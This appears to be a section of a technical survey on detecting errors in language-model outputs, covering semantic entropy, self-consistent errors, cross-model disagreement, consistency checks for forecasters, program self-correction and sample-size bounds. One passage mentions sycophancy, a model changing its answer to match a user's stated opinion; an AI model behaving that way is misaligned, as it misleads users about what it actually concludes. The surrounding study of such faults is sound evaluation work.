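**Number of samples.** According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), ten samples are typical, but small samples underestimate the entropy because they miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 40% chance of appearing among ten samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured the effect on model-written specifications for 161 programming tasks. The average entropy was 1.44 bits with five samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. The entropy of five samples can't exceed 2.32 bits, so a threshold chosen for five samples doesn't suit 30.

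**Temperature.** At a low temperature, a model may rarely produce its less likely answers, so the samples can agree even if the model is unreliable. Suppose the three cities above were single tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, although the model hasn't changed. Published tests use temperatures from 0.5 to 1, which is one reason not to compare their raw scores.

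A model may give the same answer to one prompt every time and a different answer to a paraphrase. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested a similar change by shuffling the answer options in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat stayed close to 35%, but its choice changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its choice on 31%. Paraphrasing therefore reveals instability that both repeated sampling and average accuracy can miss, as long as the new prompt still asks the same thing. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check whether the questions kept their meaning in the benchmark they paraphrased automatically.

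To judge whether two answers mean the same thing, some testers use a small model trained to recognise entailment, and others use a general language model. Both can draw distinctions that don't matter. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, to which some answers gave the date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. That method could wrongly group KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D, two different mutations whose names differ by one letter.

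### How well disagreement predicts errors

Most papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for having the model estimate whether its own answer was true. The tasks were general questions, biomedical questions and short mathematical problems.

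Later results vary much more. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 600 answers, drawing five samples each time. A simple measure of agreement scored 0.638, and asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 0.688. Semantic entropy in its usual form was misleading, because it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *BEACON* (2026) scored 0.81 by combining semantic entropy with several other signals, including whether answers survive paraphrasing, compared with about 0.58 for semantic entropy alone.

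*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by AUC-PR, which also depends on how many of the answers are wrong, so its figures aren't comparable with AUROC. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.86 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only 0.54 on WebQA's simpler questions. A developer needs to test a detector on questions like the ones it will be used on.

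A detector also has to catch enough wrong answers to justify the right ones it withholds. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) measured what happens on TriviaQA quiz questions when a system declines to answer whenever its samples disagree. The percentages below are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right, always answering | Right, declining on disagreement | Wrong, always answering | Wrong, declining on disagreement |
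|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 58.4% | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.5% | 14.8% | 40.5% | 1.7% |

With Gemma, the system avoided about half of the wrong answers and lost few right ones. With Qwen, it avoided nearly all the wrong answers but lost almost three-quarters of the right ones. Small models often vary their answers even when they are usually right.

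### Errors that repeat

The main objection to these methods is that a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes a systematic mistake in reasoning. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. On two sets of quiz and science questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and these errors have none. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the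 number of varying errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling can't detect.

Training a model to follow instructions may add to the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after such training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The original models made 38 to 104 each, and the instruction-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061. For each confident error by a tuned model, they sampled ten more answers to the same question. In 68.4% of cases, all ten repeated the error identically.

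Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the original models but only 0.51 on the tuned ones. This is hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790, which also came entirely from instruction-tuned models. The difference may partly be because Huang and colleagues concentrated on confident errors, which were only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers. Their result therefore shows a serious gap in the method, but not that it fails on most errors.

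Ganesh and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors measure consistency, not correctness. In one example, two versions of Llama 3 8B give the same wrong answer to a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. One version changes its answer when the researchers shuffle the options. The other always chooses tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An accuracy score treats the two errors alike, but a detector would flag only the version that changes its answer.

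To test the claim, the researchers ran four simple detectors on 16 models and three benchmarks. For each model, they compared the average warning scores of right and wrong answers, then those of answers that were stable across prompts and answers that weren't. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, no detector separated right answers from wrong ones.

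"Not correctness" overstates these results, because the detector modelled on SelfCheckGPT did separate right from wrong answers on the other two benchmarks. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions and left out newer methods such as semantic entropy. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the scores for each model may have hidden some of their predictive power. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that disagreement is a direct sign of instability and predicts errors to the extent that a model's errors on those questions are unstable.

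*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that checking the probability a model assigned to its own answer could catch some errors that repeat in every sample. But the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted had high probabilities by definition. In tests by Tan and colleagues, this kind of measure scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors.

### Asking a different model

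A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) score a model's uncertainty by measuring how much its answers differ from one another and how much they differ from the answers of other models of similar size. If one model always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", the first measure is zero and the second is high. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of five models. On average, using several models raised AUROC on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA.

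On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding answers from other models raised the score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Resampling either larger model alone was only slightly better than chance, and adding other models helped GPT-4o much more. Comparing models works best when a question has a single right answer. Many different summaries of the same text can be acceptable, so models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

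Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

The 87% figure covers only models that got a question wrong, while the 9.6% figure also includes questions that the other model got right or answered inconsistently. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so models give the same wrong answer more often than they would in free text.

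Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. More accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. If five judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement may be little better evidence than one judge's opinion. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) concludes that a panel chooses answers more accurately than one resampled model only if combining the models makes their errors less correlated.

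In another approach, Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on both models' internal activity to predict whether the answer was wrong. On the self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Some of the benefit probably comes from the second model knowing more. In a similar test with answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier that used only the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and adding the original model raised this only to 0.879. Unlike resampling, the method also needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

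### What the extra answers cost

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for repeated sampling at 5 to 10 times that for a single answer. Grouping ten answers by meaning then takes between 9 comparisons, if they all mean the same, and 45, if they all differ. Each comparison needs an entailment test in both directions, so there are between 18 and 90 tests, though a small model can do them.

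Gao and colleagues speed up sampling by storing the computation for earlier answers and running the model again only where a new answer differs. For example, answers to "What is the capital of Brazil?" often begin with "The capital of Brazil is", which the model needs to compute only once. They also lower the temperature for words that contribute little to the answer, so that more openings match. This made sampling up to three times as fast without lowering AUROC. Ten samples would still take more than three times as long as one, and the method needs access to the model's internal computations, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have.

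Counting samples alone is a poor way to estimate the delay. Gupta and colleagues timed several detectors on general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Samples or calls per question | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, generating quiz questions | 20 | 58.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting a model to compare | 20 | 13.4 |
| SAC³, which also rewords the question | 5 | 15.5 |
| INSIDE, which compares internal activity | 10 | 4.9 |
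| ConFactCheck, their own method | 3.8 | 9.5 |

ConFactCheck makes fewer model calls by checking only key facts. Suppose an answer includes the claim that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The software submits the question "In which years did Argentina win the World Cup?" If the reply is 1978, 1986 and 2022, it conflicts with the first answer, and the software marks the dates in the sentence as doubtful.

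A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the answer's words are according to the second model. This takes one pass through the text, while sampling methods typically need three to five full answers. Another option is to use detectors that need a lot of computation only on some inputs. Cherif's software chooses a detector for each input based on the input's characteristics, which cut total computation by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

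## Asking related questions whose answers must fit together

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes any test that only repeats the question. Asking a related question can expose the error if the two answers have to fit together. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use the example of an election. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so a model that gives the first outcome a higher probability than the second has made a mistake, and we can tell before the election takes place.

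### Building a test from a rule

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Let f(x) be the model's answer to question x. A consistency rule links a relation P between questions to a relation Q between answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the questions satisfy a condition P, the correct answers must satisfy a condition Q, so the model's answers must satisfy Q too. In the election example, P is "the first event implies the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". The tester looks for questions that satisfy P but for which the model's answers violate Q.

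| Rule | Related questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will A happen? Will A not happen? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words | The answers are equal |
| Reversal | Did A come before B? Did B come after A? | Both yes or both no |
| Monotonic change | What will the men's 100 m record be in 2028? In 2032? | The later record isn't slower |
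| Conjunction | Will A happen? Will B? Will both? | "Both" is no more likely than A or B alone, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional probability | Will A happen? If it does, will B? Will both? | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

For example, if A has a probability of 0.7 and B 0.6, the probability of both must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that several familiar faults of language models break such rules. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, violates a version of the paraphrase rule, because the model's answer to the same question changes with the user's stated opinion. In the "reversal curse", a model that has learned a fact as "A is B" can't state it as "B is A".

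If the questions are related as the tester assumed, answers that don't fit together prove that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. A careless paraphrase may describe a different event, and then two different answers can both be right.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested three tasks in which the right answers are hard to obtain, including chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. It plays far better than any person, so people can't reliably correct its ratings. But even a beginner knows that rotating the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

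| Two positions that should get the same rating | Pairs tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Before and after swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

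Large differences were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that would have lost. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so an adversary could find failures at a higher rate than the table shows.

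Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonic change | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

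Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every test except this one, and Fluri and colleagues infer that complicated rules may keep exposing errors in stronger models. But the scoring explains part of the contrast. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas for the negation rule the gap must be 0.2.

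Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Better prompting helped only with the rule it targeted. Prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together reduced strong negation violations to 2.9%, but increased strong paraphrase violations to 17.3%.

The legal tests covered two models. The first predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its verdict only in borderline cases, but rewording the fact the model gave most weight to reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts. The second, GPT-3.5-turbo, decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. For 78 of them (5%), it refused bail on the real record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse, for instance by adding a crime.

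### Contradictions within one text

The same rules apply inside a single text. A report might place a treaty before an election, the election before a war, and the war before the treaty. Any two of these statements are compatible, so software that compares sentences in pairs would miss the contradiction.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, use a method that detects contradictions among a model's statements about order. Each statement that A came before B becomes an arrow from A to B, and a contradiction appears as a loop. The software then arranges the items in an order that fits most of the arrows and counts those that point backwards. Finding the best order is too slow for large sets, so the count may be somewhat too high.

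In a test of this method on separate answers, 12 models compared every pair of items in a set. For 20 recent items, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.05%, or two backward arrows out of a possible 190, and Qwen3-235B scored 63%. For ancient items, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% and Qwen3-235B scored 57%. In a test on family relations, DeepSeek-R1 made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. To run the method on a text, software must first extract the relations, and extraction mistakes can create or hide a loop.

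In cross-examination, a person or a second model asks follow-up questions about a claim. If a woman in a biography was born in 1950 and graduated in 1968, the examiner can ask her age at graduation. An answer of 22 contradicts the biography. The ConFactCheck software described earlier does a simple version of this, with one question for each key fact. Fluri and colleagues mention work from 2023 that cross-examined models over several turns to find "soft" inconsistencies, which suggest an error without proving one. That work used questions with known answers. When the answer isn't known, the examiner still has to decide whether the original claim or the later reply is wrong.

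### Making questions for forecasters

Fluri and colleagues wrote or checked many of their questions by hand and scored each rule differently. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process and gave all the rules a common score. Their software works in four steps:

1. It collects base questions. The main tests used 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had generated from news articles. The outcomes were already known, but the events had happened after the tested models' training data ended.
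2. GPT-4o turns these into sets of related questions for ten rules. From questions about A and B, for example, it writes one about both happening and one about at least one happening. To avoid pairing SpaceX's value with Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rates 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the software keeps the best 200 for each rule.
3. Another model call rejects sets whose questions don't have the intended relation.
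4. The software puts each question to the forecaster separately and scores the answers as a set.

The wording of the questions remains a weak point. One published example is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the detailed conditions include landings up to 31 December 2030. If the negated question used the other deadline, two reasonable answers would seem contradictory.

### The profit a bettor could guarantee

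Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. If a bookmaker used these as prices, a contract paying $1 if the event happens would cost $0.60, and so would a contract paying $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sold one of each would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no combination of such bets guarantees a profit against it. Probabilities that pass this test are called *coherent*. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the theorem.

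At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the trade without limit, so the total profit wouldn't measure how serious the inconsistency is. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a bookmaker whose prices move as people bet. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p gains ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score V, which they call the arbitrage metric, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome.

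For the negation rule, let a be the model's probability for the event. Let b be 1 minus its probability for the negation, which is the probability of the event that the second answer implies. The model is consistent if a = b. The trader moves the event's price to p and the negation's price to 1 − p, so the total profit is

2 ln p − ln a − ln b if the event happens

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln(1 − b) if it doesn't

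Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second. The worst case is therefore best when the two are equal, which happens when

p / (1 − p) = √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Putting this p back into either line gives

V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so both products are 0.24 and p is 0.5. The score is

V = −2 ln(2√0.24) ≈ −2 ln 0.980 ≈ 0.041

The two bets confirm this. If the event happens, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.182 on the event and gains ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.223 on the negation, a profit of 0.041. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.223 on the event and loses 0.182 on the negation, so the profit is the same.

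Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as failed if V is 0.01 or more. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6, which total 110%, score just over this threshold, while 0.6 and 0.6 score about four times as much. Some tolerance is necessary because a model's answers vary slightly between runs. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51, for example, score only 0.0001, so they pass. But 0.01 is a convention, and a different threshold would give different failure rates.

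The score penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057. The heavier penalty is sensible because the first answer implies that the negation has a probability of 0.11, eleven times the 0.01 given by the second.

### How far consistency predicted accuracy

Because the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives results for five of the ten rules. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The correlations are between inconsistency and the Brier score across all the forecasters,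 so a positive figure means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | o1-mini's failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini's failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
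| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional probability rule was the best predictor of accuracy, but on news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation rule tended to be less accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase rules, which helps explain why these rules are weaker evidence of accuracy.

Over all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so this measure of inconsistency predicted forecasting accuracy only a little better than an exam that does not test forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and exclude forecasters that did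 worse than always answering 50%. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's probabilities with the prices the trader would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment on the reverse effect, in which training a model on the outcomes of past forecasts also reduced its consistency violations, although the training didn't target them.

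### Results for newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They used de Finetti's theorem to check all the implications of a set of answers at once instead of one rule at a time. The models had to forecast the next day's return on a stock, divided into four ranges. Combining the ranges gives 14 events, and the researchers asked for the probability of each in a separate question. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the next, and 0.8167 for the two together, although the first two add up to 0.7833.

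Their score is the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. If a model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.6 each, the score is 0.1. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 therefore doesn't apply on this scale.

Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, with lower scores meaning greater coherence. No model was fully coherent, and the newer commercial models all scored worse than GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores but not their coherence scores.

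In further experiments, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended on the prompt. Adding "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" was among the changes that made the answers most incoherent, and even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. When the model answered the same question five times, 95% of the answers were identical, so resampling would have missed most of the inconsistency. The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt. Cross-examination therefore works better when each question is asked in a new conversation, where the model can't adjust its answer to fit the others.

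In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple rules, one about mutually exclusive outcomes and one about outcomes that imply one another. The tests compared possible outcomes of a single event, which may explain the result, because models that see such outcomes side by side can easily make their probabilities fit together.

Yuan and colleagues compared ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, and generated related questions for each forecast. The table shows the change in the forecaster's Brier score and in violations of rules that require probabilities to add up to 1. Negative figures are improvements.

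| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained for the task reads all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| A model without this training reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The first method gave the best forecasts, though it left some contradictions. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, so most of its gain came from information about why the forecasts differed.

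### When related answers give a guarantee

For some mathematical problems, asking related questions can establish that an answer is almost certainly right. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed this idea under the name program checking. The checker runs the untrusted program on several inputs related to the original one. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, program checking gives a probabilistic guarantee for one particular input, while formal verification covers all inputs in advance.

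The earlier test with shuffled networks can work this way, with the untrusted program as the prover. If the program answers that two networks are different, the checker runs the test by asking it whether each shuffled copy is the same as the first network. If the program answers "same", the checker can use further questions to find which points correspond and then test that matching directly.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed that related questions can also correct a faulty program. Their simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take f(x) = 7x on the whole numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of any sum or product. Suppose a program is wrong only on 12, which is 1% of inputs, and always returns 94 instead of 84. Asking it about 12 again therefore doesn't help.

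The remedy is to pick a random number r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). With x = 12 and r = 50, the program returns 34 for f(62) and 50 for f(50). The difference is −16, which equals 84 modulo 100, the correct answer.

This works for any x because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs. Each therefore has a 1% chance of hitting an error, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2%. Here the method fails only for r = 12 and r = 0. If the user tries three independent values of r and takes the majority, the result is wrong only if at least two tries fail, which has a probability of at most

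3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. More tries make it as small as the user likes. A majority vote over repeated answers, by contrast, would return 94 every time.

The method works only if the program f is already right on most inputs. If f is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, a single try can fail with probability up to 2ε, so a majority vote is guaranteed to help only if ε is below 1/4. A user can test this without knowing any right answers, by drawing random x and y and checking whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* proves that if the fraction δ of these tests that fail is below 1/16, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

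A moderately good pass rate doesn't show that a function is close to linear. The MIT notes include a function, due to Don Coppersmith, that returns 0, 1 or −1 depending on the remainder when x is divided by 3. It passes seven-ninths of the tests, yet it differs from every linear function on at least two-thirds of the inputs.

Even a perfect pass rate shows only that the program computes *some* linear function. A program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every time, and self-correction would then reproduce the wrong function. The tester therefore needs a second test that is specific to the intended function, and Warmbrand (2003) describes one in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. In the example, adding 1 to the input must add 7 to the result, so a program that multiplies by 8 fails.

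One pair of tests in Warmbrand, for multiplication with wrap-around, accepts programs that err on at most one input in 864 and rejects those that err on at least one in 16. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 190 of the other.

### What open questions lack

Suppose a user asks a model which protein a cancer drug acts on. No formula derives the answer from the targets of two randomly chosen drugs. The user can still rephrase the question, negate it or ask for a list of drugs that act on the same protein, but these questions are all about the same fact, so a single error can make every answer wrong. In self-correction, by contrast, the random value r moves the calculation away from the input that causes the error.

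A linearity test measures a program's error rate from the program's own answers, because every correct program obeys the same equation. To estimate a language model's error rate on questions about drugs, somebody has to look up enough of the right answers, and the estimate applies only to similar questions.

If no answers are checked against known facts, they may fit together and still be false. Lin and colleagues imagine a model in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre, with no contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can guarantee a profit against that forecaster, although almost any bet against the forecast would win.

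If a model's answers to properly related questions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may still all be wrong. A few verified facts, such as entries from a drug database, can rule out many of these consistent but false sets of answers, though only where the facts are relevant to the question.

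## Choosing and combining checks by guarantee, scope and cost

No single kind of check suits every output. A grammar can't determine whether a refund is due, and checking that one list is in order doesn't require a proof. The table compares the four kinds and treats runtime monitors as checks on finished outputs.

| | Constrained decoding | Check on a finished output | Formal proof | Consistency check |
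|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass guarantees | The finished output has the permitted form | This output has the property, if the checker is sound | The property holds for every input that meets the precondition | These answers don't conflict |
| What a failure shows | The output didn't fit within the length limit, or the grammar left no good way to finish | The output lacks the property, or the rule is too strict | Nothing, unless the search found a real counterexample | At least one answer is wrong, if the questions are related as assumed |
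| Properties that fit | Formats, grammars, some rules about types | Anything a program can compute from the output, and the order of actions | Behaviour of programs, and theorems | Facts and forecasts with no direct test |
| What must be trusted | Grammar, parser, handling of tokens | Rule, checking program, the data it reads | Specification, verifier, and the compiler or machine model | The relation between the questions, and whatever compares the answers |
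| How cost grows | With output length, plus preparation for each grammar | With output length, or with the number of tests or actions | With the difficulty of the proof, which is hard to predict | With the number of answers, and faster if every pair is compared |

Some checks leave evidence that others can examine. Kekatos and colleagues count a technique as a formal method only if it produces something an independent tool could check, such as a proof, a counterexample or a monitor's verdict. A model's judgment that two texts agree doesn't qualify, and its judgment that they disagree can also be wrong. *DocPrism* (2025) describes a tool that uses a model to compare code with its documentation. The model's misreading of the code or documentation, or faulty reasoning about them, caused 48% of the tool's false alarms.

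### Four questions for choosing a check

1. Can the property be stated formally? If only part of it can, split it. For a letter refusing a refund, software can check the amount and the policy, but a person or a model has to judge the tone. Where nothing can be stated formally, consistency checks can expose some errors, though not those a model repeats every time.
2. Must it hold on all inputs or only on this one? For one output, a direct check is usually enough, and constrained decoding can enforce a format. A program that will run on inputs nobody has seen needs a proof, or a test of every input if there are few.
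3. How costly is a false acceptance? If somebody will notice the error and can easily correct it, ordinary tests may be enough. If the output triggers a payment, a sound checker should run first, and a person should handle the cases it can't settle.
4. Is there time to search for a proof? If not, the program can check its own results as it runs. An unproved sorting function can pass each list through a test for order and contents and report an error if the test fails. The user then never receives a wrong list, but may sometimes receive none.

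In their survey of agent safety, Dantas and colleagues recommend runtime monitors for agents that decide their steps as they go, because verifying an agent in advance requires knowing its whole workflow.

### What 300 clean samples establish

Whatever checks a developer chooses, some faulty outputs may get through. The developer can estimate how many by drawing accepted outputs at random and examining them more thoroughly, for instance by having an expert read them. As with random tests of a function, n independent samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n if a fraction p of outputs are faulty. The upper bound U at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

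(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean samples, U is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 samples would all be clean less than 5% of the time. A good approximation of U for n clean samples is 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had the side effect.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean samples needed |
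|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The first figure comes from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The second, for software that reads financial documents, comes from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). One failure in 300 samples raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At 100,000 queries a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 failures a day.

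The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs sampled. A bound calculated from 300 refund questions from ordinary customers does not cover customers who are trying to trick the chatbot, and one calculated from 300 answers to a single prompt does not cover other prompts.

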